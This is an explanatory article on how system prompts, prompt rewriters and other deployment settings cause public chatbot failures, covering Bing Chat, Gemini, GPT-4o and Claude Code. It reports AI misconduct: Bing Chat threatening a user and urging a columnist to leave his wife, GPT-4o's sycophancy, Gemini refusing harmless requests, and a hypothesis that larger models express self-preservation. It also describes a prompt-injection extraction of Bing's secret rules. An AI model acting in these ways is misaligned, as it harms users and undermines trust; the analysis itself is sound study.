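# System prompts and deployment changes as a cause of public chatbot failures

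## How instructions and settings shape a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a trained language model and the software that a company runs around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Training fixes these weights. Everything else that shapes the answers makes up the deployment layer: written instructions, components that reword the user's request, rules for choosing among models, filters and settings. A company can change any of these without changing the weights, and users see only that the chatbot has started to behave differently.

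Companies and outside observers have blamed the deployment layer, meaning the instructions and settings around a model, for several well-known failures. These include the erratic conversations of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, the historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini in 2024, the offensive posts of xAI's Grok in 2025 and a decline in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in 2026. Judging such claims requires knowing what happens between a user's message and the answer. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its published rules for model behaviour cover only the model, while the system people use also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

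### The path of a message

In many products the first step is routing, the choice of which model will answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model, and that many critics blamed the router when the launch went badly. ChatGPT now leaves more of the choice to users. According to OpenAI's help article *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026), subscribers set the thinking level themselves, but ChatGPT switches those on the $200 plan to the older GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

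Some products then pass the request through a prompt rewriter, which alters or expands the user's words before they reach the model that answers. Rewriters are common in image generation. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents one that uses a language model to add detail and is on unless the developer turns it off. In Google's example, a request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, becomes a paragraph that adds a bow tie, a crisp white shirt and a dramatic shadow. OpenAI documents a similar step that adds a "warm, heartwarming style" to a request for a cat hugging an otter.

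These additions can reflect a company's policy as well as its taste. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the prompt rewriter for DALL-E 3, an image model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. The rewriter was meant to produce "more diverse and higher-quality images", and customers could not turn it off. Developers could find the revised wording in the data returned with the image, but someone who sees only the image cannot tell which details came from the original request.

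Next the harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools and passes on its output, assembles the text that the model will process. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which collected 407 such prompts, likens them to configuration files. Retrieved material (search results, files, saved notes about the user) and the conversation so far follow the system prompt. The model keeps no record of its own between messages, so the harness resends the earlier turns each time.

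The same model can work under quite different instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps send a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that Anthropic revises it periodically. These revisions do not apply to the API, which developers use to build the same models into their own products. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, but not the versions used in chats with web search.

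The model then generates an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same input can produce different answers. Settings also affect the answer. For example, Claude Code sends the model an "effort" value that controls how long it reasons before answering.

In the simplest arrangement, filtering comes last, though many products also filter the request before the model generates an answer. The filters are often classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests or harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so words the user never typed can trigger them. If a classifier flags a request for, say, penetration testing, Claude reruns it on an older model and labels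 the answer to show the change. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back. Requests made through the API switch to an older model only if the developer has configured this.

### One added sentence

Imagine a town library with a chatbot on its website. A visitor asks about bringing a dog, and the harness assembles the following text (markers, left out here, show the model where each part begins):

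> You are the assistant of Millbrook Library. Answer questions about the library politely and briefly. Today is Thursday, 12 March. From the library's website: the library opens on Saturdays from 10 to 4. Assistance dogs are welcome in the building. The visitor's question: Can I bring my dog on Saturday?

A competent model will probably answer that assistance dogs are welcome, that the website has no rule about other dogs, and that the visitor should ask at the desk. Suppose the staff, tired of telephone calls, then add one sentence to the system prompt: "Always give a clear yes or no, and do not refer visitors to the desk." The model is now instructed to answer yes or no, although the website text does not settle the question. It may well invent a rule for the library and reply, "No, we only allow assistance dogs."

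The sentence does not mention dogs, and neither the model's weights nor the visitor's question changed. A librarian who tested the new prompt with "Are you open on Saturday?" would have found the answers shorter and better, because the website does contain the answer to that question.

An instruction from the operator carries more weight than the same instruction from a user. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and trains its models to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict, within limits that no operator can override. Operators need this ranking to build reliable products, but it also means that a careless line in the system prompt can prevail over a user's objection.

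### How a deployment change differs from training

Changing a model's weights takes several steps, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers fine-tune a base model on examples of ideal answers, then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They test many small adjustments separately and combine them in one updated model. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to its model GPT-4o in about a year. A prompt edit, by contrast, takes a few minutes to write, plus whatever testing the company chooses to add.

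The difference in speed was visible in April 2025, when one of those updates made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

A new model and a prompt edit can both reach all of a product's users quickly. OpenAI rolled out the faulty model to all ChatGPT users in two days, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put their number at 500 million a week. A prompt edit can reach everyone at once, unless the company releases it in stages. But it affects only that product, which gives investigators a clue to the cause of a failure. When users complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that the API was unaffected, as it reported in *An update on recent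 Claude Code quality reports*. A fault in the model's weights should have shown up there too.

Companies can undo a prompt edit by restoring the earlier wording. Anthropic added a harmful line to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16 and removed it on April 20. A company can also return to an older set of weights, as OpenAI did, but it then loses the update's improvements along with its faults. Either way, someone first has to find the change that caused the problem, which can take far longer than reversing it. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first could not distinguish them from the ordinary variation in user feedback.

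Model updates and prompt edits usually differ most in how much testing they get. A new OpenAI model goes through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small share of users. These checks did not stop the sycophantic update, which OpenAI launched even though some of the experts had felt that the model was slightly off. Prompt edits have tended to get less testing. Anthropic did test its line for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, but it promised only afterwards to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

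### Four kinds of failure

Faults enter the deployment layer in different ways, and the way in decides who could have caught them.

- A reviewed instruction with unforeseen effects: somebody wrote it, colleagues tested and approved it, and it did something that nobody had looked for. The line that Anthropic withdrew belongs here. It capped the length of Claude's messages because the new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, and it made the programming worse.
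- An unauthorized change: somebody alters the live system without the approval that the company's own rules require. The words may do exactly what their writer wanted. xAI gave this explanation in May 2025, after Grok had brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- A dormant instruction or fault switched on by another change: the library once ran a children's quiz in which the chatbot talked like a pirate, and the old instruction still sits in a file that the harness no longer loads. An engineer reorganises the files, and it loads again. A reviewer of the engineer's work would find no new wording to object to.
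- A routing or settings error: the instructions are sound, but the request goes to an unsuitable model or travels with a wrong value. On March 26 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Through a bug it went on discarding reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

The types of failure are not sharply separated. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, a settings error that it later called "the wrong tradeoff", although the change was deliberate and backed by internal tests. Failures can also overlap. The effort setting, the discarded reasoning and the length limit affected different users at different times, and from outside they looked like one vague decline.

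### The restore-and-compare test

To find out whether a deployment change caused a failure, investigators can keep the model's weights fixed, restore the old text or setting, send the same requests again, and see whether the failure stops. The effect of the change is the share of answers that fail with the new text or setting minus the share that fail with the old one. A clearly positive difference shows that the change caused the failure.

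Because answers vary from one run to the next, a handful of trials proves little. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, the faulty version will still give 50 good answers in a row 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), so a tester who sees such a run after restoring the old prompt has only weak evidence that the change fixed the fault. The faulty version would give 200 good answers in a row less than 2% of the time. The tester also has to keep everything else in the layer the same. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the fault with the discarded reasoning partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions.

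Anthropic tested Claude Code's system prompt by removing lines to measure the effect of each, a method known as ablation. On one evaluation, the prompt's length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This evidence is good but narrow. Earlier evaluations had found no effect, so the result depended on testing the ability that the limit happened to damage.

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows why reducing a behavior by editing the system prompt does not establish that the prompt caused it. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts from before and after the fix in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) and showed that the earlier one directed the model to adapt to the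 user's tone. Three days later, on May 2, OpenAI attributed the problem to training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The prompt edit had reduced the flattery, but this is consistent with either explanation, because a new instruction can suppress a habit learned in training as well as replace a bad instruction. Separating the two would require running the new weights with the old prompt and the old weights with the new prompt, and OpenAI did not report such a comparison in its account.

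Even a clean result does not clear the model. After Anthropic's report Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models "were not to blame" and that the harness was. As an account of what had changed, this is right. But restoring the old text only shows that these weights fail with the new text and do not fail without it. Another model might have handled the same instruction safely. Asked about the dog, it might have replied that it could not give a yes or no because the website covered only assistance dogs. Suppose the library had tried two models with both prompts and counted invented rules:

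| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 30% |
| Model B | 1% | 2% |

If a library's chatbot runs on model A and starts failing after a prompt change, restoring the old prompt will eliminate nearly all the failures, and the library will conclude that the prompt caused them. Keeping the new prompt and switching to model B will eliminate almost as many, which will make the model seem to be the cause. Both are causes, because the failures require a bad instruction and a model that follows it too readily, though the prompt is easier to fix.

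In the Claude Code case, the equal drop for two models suggests that the instruction was a poor one for more than one model. Still, Anthropic wrote it to curb the wordiness that Opus 4.7 had from training, which Anthropic says also makes that model better at hard problems. The case fits Ezell and colleagues' view that an incident results from a chain of causes, which can include training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding.

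Almost nobody outside the company can run either comparison, because both require the exact weights, the old prompt text and a working copy of the harness. Journalists and researchers have had to work from whatever they could obtain, which for Bing Chat was a leaked list of rules.

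## What the leaked Bing Chat rules did and did not explain

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing that included Bing Chat, a chatbot that used an OpenAI model to search the web and answer from the results. At first only selected testers had access. On February 8, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, a hidden list of instructions. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), he used prompt injection, in which a user words a message so that the model follows it instead of the operator's instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same list a day later with a different message. The list gave the chatbot a secret name, Sydney.

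A chatbot asked for its instructions can make up a plausible set, so the agreement between two separate attempts was some evidence that the rules were real. Microsoft removed most of the remaining doubt on February 14, when its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Liu's list was genuine and part of "an evolving list of controls". On February 13, Coxxs (2023), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, had posted a copy that matches von Hagen's almost line for line but has a stricter advertising rule. Von Hagen's version allowed the chatbot to look for relevant advertisements, while the later copy required it to do so whenever the user was clearly shopping. Microsoft may have tightened the rule that week, or different testers may have had different versions.

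Meanwhile, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot turned hostile. Willison (2023) collected several in *Bing*. In one, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The film had been released two months earlier, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and finally demanded an apology. When von Hagen asked what the chatbot knew about him, it searched the web and mentioned his posts about its rules. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said that its rules were more important than not harming him.

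On February 16 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), about a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers.

### What the rules asked for

Most of the forty or so rules covered routine matters, such as when to search and how to format an answer. The identity rules defined Sydney as the chat mode of Bing. It had to identify itself as "Bing Search", not as an assistant, and could not disclose the name Sydney. Its answers had to be informative, logical and "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and not vague, controversial or off-topic.

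Other rules dealt with refusals. The chatbot had to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, creative writing for politicians, activists or heads of state, and requests for copyrighted books or lyrics. If a user asked for something harmful or tried to "manipulate Sydney", the chatbot could do the task with a short disclaimer if the answer was harmless, summarise search results neutrally, or do a similar but harmless task. The final rule required it to refuse to reveal or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

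Nothing in the list calls for insults, threats or declarations of love, and several rules exclude them. The *Avatar* argument broke the rule to be positive, and the advances to Roose broke the rule against going off-topic. The chatbot also revealed the name Sydney to a number of people, as well as the list itself, though it was supposed to keep both secret. In all these cases the model failed to follow an instruction, and the wording of an instruction does little to explain why a model ignores it.

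In the reply to von Hagen, however, some of the words seem to have come from the rules. The chatbot called its rules "confidential and permanent", just as the list did. It then gave its options for handling harmful requests (a disclaimer, a harmless summary, a similar harmless task) in the same order as the list. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* thought that the rules were clearly responsible for the phrase, which the chatbot used even where permanence had nothing to do with the question. The same person suspected that the instruction to resist manipulation had made the chatbot more aggressive. That is plausible for users who asked about the rules, as von Hagen did. But the rule only required a refusal, and the chatbot also threatened to report him to the authorities. The rule also does not explain a quarrel over the date.

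Willison also suggested, only half seriously, that the chatbot may have been so strange because Microsoft had asked it to be entertaining and engaging. An unconfirmed copy of later Bing instructions, posted on GitHub as *Prompts Instructions*, still has that line, but it also forbids the chatbot to be "accusing, rude, controversial or defensive". If the copy is authentic, Microsoft dealt with the hostility without removing the line.

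The leaked list may also have been incomplete. In the LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen, who at first dismissed the leaks as largely invented, pointed out that a Microsoft manager had said the leaks omitted the prompt's example conversations. Another participant disputed that the leaks were invented, saying he had extracted the text many times and that it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a real prompt would. He also reported finding a sample conversation with a "Human A". Such examples can influence a chatbot's tone at least as strongly as a rule about tone, so the leaked rules could be genuine but lack the most influential part of the prompt.

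### Long conversations and search results

Microsoft itself attributed the problems to long sessions in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. The reasons it gave were that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

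This is plausible, because the whole conversation is sent to the model again with each new message, so the rules become a smaller part of what the model reads. After twenty rounds of an argument, the text the model has to continue is mostly argument.

The reported cases only partly fit this explanation. Roose's conversation was long, but in the excerpts that Willison reproduced from the *Avatar* exchange, the chatbot wrote "You are wasting my time and yours" at about the user's eighth message, well short of fifteen. Length cannot explain the threat to von Hagen, which seems to have come in the first reply, since it opens with the greeting that the rules reserved for the start of a conversation.

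But the model had received search results about von Hagen before it replied. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, could not reproduce the reported behaviour by sending the same messages as other users, but succeeded when he asked the chatbot about von Hagen. On February 14, Ars Technica reported a similar response to its own article on the leak, under the headline "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article" (Willison, 2024, *Notes from Bing Chat*). Search results saying that it had been hacked may have led the model to write as a hacked and angry machine would. This explanation also places the trigger in the deployment layer, but it does not depend on anything in the leaked rules.

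A trigger has an effect only if the model responds to it. Willison noted that ChatGPT, public since the end of November 2022, had produced nothing like the range of strange replies that Bing Chat produced in a few days.

### The case for a fault in training

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had started the LessWrong discussion with his post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, since many of the failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. By "misaligned" he meant that the chatbot did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and the leaked rules support that claim.

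Hubinger also raised what he called a "scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat might run on a larger model and that such behaviour might be harder to train out of larger models. Experiments he had worked on gave this some support, because the largest models more often expressed a wish for self-preservation. Another participant pointed out that the same experiments had found that large models tend to agree with the user, but Bing Chat had become famous for refusing to. Branwen answered that it was cooperative enough until an argument began. Hubinger also listed several other possible causes and said it was hard to choose among them without knowing how the model had been trained.

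Branwen guessed that Microsoft had received an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 and had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, skipping the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward signals come from people's comparisons of answers. A model trained only to imitate dialogues will answer politely in a polite conversation, but in a quarrel it will produce what people tend to write in quarrels, because no rater has marked it down for doing so.

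Branwen had some evidence that Bing Chat's model had not been trained with RLHF. Bing Chat repeated itself in a way that models without RLHF often do. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for the new models, described fine-tuning and automated tests but did not mention RLHF. The existence of the leaked list made Willison suspect the same thing, since Microsoft seemed to have described the behaviour it wanted instead of training the model to show it. The list is weak evidence, because companies also give system prompts to models that have had RLHF. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, sided with Branwen in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023), but called his view a "zero-inside-info" guess.

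Later evidence supported part of the theory. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI had made the model, so its warning deserves more weight than outsiders' guesses, although the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

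The claim that Bing Chat lacked RLHF is less certain. In a later New Yorker article, Charles Duhigg described RLHF on Microsoft's version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of its answers. Branwen suspected that this work came after the trouble in February, but the article left the timing unclear. A LessWrong participant suggested instead that Bing Chat may have received RLHF and that its makers chose a bad personality for it.

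### The earlier tests in India

On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before Bing Chat's launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it became rude when compared with another robot, and that it answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) wrote in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that Fortune could not confirm the replies but that they resembled those from February.

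If the hostile replies from Gupta's chatbot are real, the hostility predates the February version of Microsoft's rules. That counts against any theory that depends on a recent change of wording. But nobody has published that chatbot's instructions, and they may have included the same secrecy rule.

It also matters which model Gupta was talking to, and the published accounts do not identify it. Roulston said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. The technology site Winaero reported that the first versions lacked the later one's personality and that this changed in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI supplied a new model. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India but confirmed it after a New Yorker investigation of the tests, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam. If Gupta's chatbot ran on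 GPT-4, the hostility may have arrived with that model, much as Branwen supposed, but if it ran on an older one, GPT-4 was not needed to produce it.

### Haste

Many observers blamed the rushed release. Bing Chat appeared about ten weeks after ChatGPT, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". According to Madhyamam, Microsoft also ran the GPT-4 test in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

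Haste is compatible with the other explanations, because a hurried company can write a poor prompt, cut training short or fail to test long conversations. It helps to explain why nobody caught the fault. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had focused on accuracy, security and responsible AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

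Scott had a point about very long conversations with a determined journalist. But Gupta complained on Microsoft's own forum. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who drew attention to the complaint in February, noted that the service representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

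### What the leak could prove

No published ablation separates these explanations. Doing so would have required comparing the February model's answers with and without the secrecy rule, and then with and without search results. Testing the training explanation would have required giving the same rules to a model with different training, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft, which controlled the prompt and the search system, has not published such tests, and the comparisons open to outsiders all changed several things at once. For example, Bing Chat and ChatGPT differed in model, instructions and web access.

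The leaked rules are good evidence that Microsoft asked for a positive chatbot that stayed on topic, relied on search results and hid its code name. Microsoft did not ask for hostility in any of the leaked rules. The rules also show where some of the language in the reply to von Hagen came from. They do not explain why the model behaved as it did, since another model, like the library's model B, might have received the same rules and never started an argument about the date.

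### The cap as a remedy

The limit on conversations was a deployment change. Microsoft allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

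A cap like this can work even if the fault came from training, because it keeps the model out of situations where it misbehaves. In the excerpts that Willison published, the cap would have ended the *Avatar* conversation before the chatbot became abusive. It would not have prevented the reply to von Hagen, if that was the first in its conversation. The cap also took long conversations away from people who had been enjoying them, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media.

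Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day the following week. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) reported limits of 10 and 120 by March 8, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported an increase to 30 and 300 on June 1. The June limit allowed conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed the problem, so by then the company must have been relying on something other than short conversations to prevent it.

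Several changes could explain the chatbot's later behavior. By late February it was declining to discuss its feelings or the name Sydney, and Microsoft soon let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. The unconfirmed later instructions told the chatbot to stop replying and end the conversation whenever it disagreed with the user. Microsoft may also have retrained or replaced the model. When Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, announced the March increase in chat limits, he credited "steady progress with quality of experience" and did not say what his engineers had changed.

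## Gemini's image failure and the evidence for prompt rewriting

Outsiders had Bing Chat's instructions but could not show that those instructions had caused its behaviour. With Google's chatbot Gemini, a hidden step that added ethnic and gender terms to users' requests would explain most of the strange pictures it produced in February 2024, but the evidence for that step is indirect. Google does not mention it in its explanation, and the people who have described it inferred it from the pictures, quoted the chatbot or relied on unnamed employees.

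### What Gemini drew

Google added image generation to Gemini at the beginning of that month, using its Imagen 2 model. Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation* describes one of the posts that started the controversy, in which requests for Australian, American, British and German women all produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, pointed out that these results were not incorrect.

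The historical pictures were harder to defend. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reported that a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) showed that Gemini produced soldiers of several races when asked for a 1943 German soldier, and historically implausible kings when asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". Other users complained that they could not get images of white people at all. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quoted a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini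 acknowledge that white people existed.

Nobody outside Google knows how common these results were, and users had little reason to post pictures that came out as expected. Shortly before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter tried six requests, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. A press report that downes.ca reposted included two white-looking women among Gemini's pictures of "an American woman". These small checks show that Gemini did not replace white people in every picture.

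On Wednesday, February 21, Google said that it was generally good for Gemini to show a wide range of people but that it was "missing the mark here". The next morning it stopped Gemini from drawing people. Six months later, on August 28, Google announced that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers who used Gemini in English (9to5Google, 2024). Free users had to wait until February 2025, according to Ryan at the technology site MakeUseOf. In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google credited "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google did not say whether it had changed the way requests reached the image model.

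### Google's explanation

Google's fullest account came the day after the pause, when senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. It also wanted Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

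Raghavan conceded that Google had introduced the variety on purpose and had not limited it to the requests it suited. He did not say where in the system the tuning took place, and "tuning" could refer to further training of a model or to rewording a prompt. OpenAI uses the word in the second sense in a document on its image model DALL-E 3, which describes "just tuning the system prompt". Raghavan did call the Gemini app separate from Google's "underlying AI models", which hints that the fault lay in the app and not in Imagen 2, but he may only have meant to reassure customers who used those models elsewhere.

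Excessive caution, the second fault Raghavan named, fits Gemini's refusals better than prompt rewriting does. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the refusals to rewriting, but adding ethnic terms to a request leads to a wrong picture, not a refusal. Raghavan did not explain how the caution grew. A model's weights do not change by themselves, so Google must have retrained something or altered an instruction or filter.

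### A rule without a condition

Krawczyk gave a person walking a dog as an example of a request that should produce a variety of people. Suppose a prompt rewriter follows the rule "When a request involves people, specify a range of ethnicities and genders." Given that request, it sends the image model several versions, such as one with an elderly Korean man and another with a young Black woman. The user didn't specify these details, and without the rewriter the image model would have filled them in with whatever was most common in its training pictures.

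When the user asks for a 1943 German soldier, the rewriter applies the same rule, and the people it specifies include an Asian woman in a German uniform of 1943. The image model draws what the text describes, so the picture is historically inaccurate even though both components worked as designed.

Users can settle a person's appearance by stating it, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, or by naming a time and place. The rule needs a condition that covers both, and it is easy to miss the second. A rewriter that checks only for words about race or gender will leave the veterinarian alone but still change the soldier, because "1943 German soldier" contains no such word.

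| Request | Always vary | Vary unless the user states race or gender | Vary unless the user or history settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog | Right | Right | Right |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A 1943 German soldier | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Even the last column requires knowledge that a short rule cannot supply. Users also mocked Gemini's pictures of a pope (an Indian woman and a Black man) and of Vikings. The Washington Post noted that the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but that several of the cardinals then considered likely successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. It also cited archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, so a rewriter that made everyone in a historical picture white would also make mistakes.

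### Evidence for a rewriter

The pictures are the first piece of evidence. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told The Washington Post that two kinds of intervention could have produced them. Google might have added terms, perhaps chosen at random, to users' requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have made ten pictures for each request, ranked them by skin tone and shown the four with the darkest-skinned people.

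Ranking can only promote pictures that the image model has already made. Ten pictures of a chef might well include several darker-skinned people, but the model seems unlikely to have drawn a Founding Father in a Native American headdress unless the prompt called for it. Added words therefore explain the Founding Father pictures better than ranking does, though Google could have used both methods. Adding terms at random would also explain the white engineers and teachers in the Post's test, if "white" was among the terms or if some requests went through unchanged.

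Several users got Gemini to describe the process. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse* reports a conversation in which the chatbot, after some prodding, wrote that it had added words such as "diverse", "South Asian" and "non-binary" to a request for a leprechaun. Andrew Torba, who runs a competing AI platform, gave a similar explanation on X. Gemini's account is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent an explanation of how it works, and Google did not confirm this one, whereas Microsoft did confirm the Bing rules. Ars Technica also mentions a user who persuaded Gemini to explain itself and gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of inserted terms, so the two reports may be based on the same conversation.

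Journalists differed in how sure they were that Gemini rewrote prompts. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert such terms. Platformer stated this as fact but gave no source. The newsletter also promised that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts" on the podcast Hard Fork. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a post that also covers the Hard Fork interview, says he gave only a generic answer, that the system should do what the user wants and that this had been dumb.

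The most specific evidence came from Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published in Pirate Wires in March and based on conversations with Google employees. By his account, when a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite it. "Show me an auto mechanic" became a set of requests, including ones for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Google had trained this smaller model on examples that another language model generated from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The image model then checked the rewritten requests against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those as well. One person close to the project told Solana that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours on this".

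Solana did not name his sources, and his article is a polemic against Google's diversity policies, so he had a motive to make the system sound excessive. But his technical account deserves some weight. It describes a specific sequence of components and includes details that add nothing to his political argument, such as how the smaller model was trained. The design was also realistic, since OpenAI had tested something very similar for DALL-E 3 the year before.

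Solana's account is also compatible with Google's. If the rewriter was a trained model, Google could have "tuned" it in the ordinary sense, and Raghavan's post would be accurate but incomplete. To fix such a rewriter, Google would have had to write new training examples that left historical requests unchanged, then retrain and test it, which is more work than deleting a sentence from a system prompt.

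The prompt rewriter that Google Cloud documents for developers is weak evidence about the cause of Gemini's failure, because it belongs to the later models Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 and is meant to add detail, not diversity.

The evidence makes a prompt rewriter the most probable cause of the historical errors, but does not confirm it. A rewritten request from Gemini, shown with the image it produced, would come much closer to confirmation, but Ars Technica, Platformer and Solana did not publish one. Users had already obtained that kind of evidence for OpenAI's image generators.

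### What OpenAI had already published

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2, an earlier image model, after users complained of biased pictures. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the change was applied "at the system level" when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

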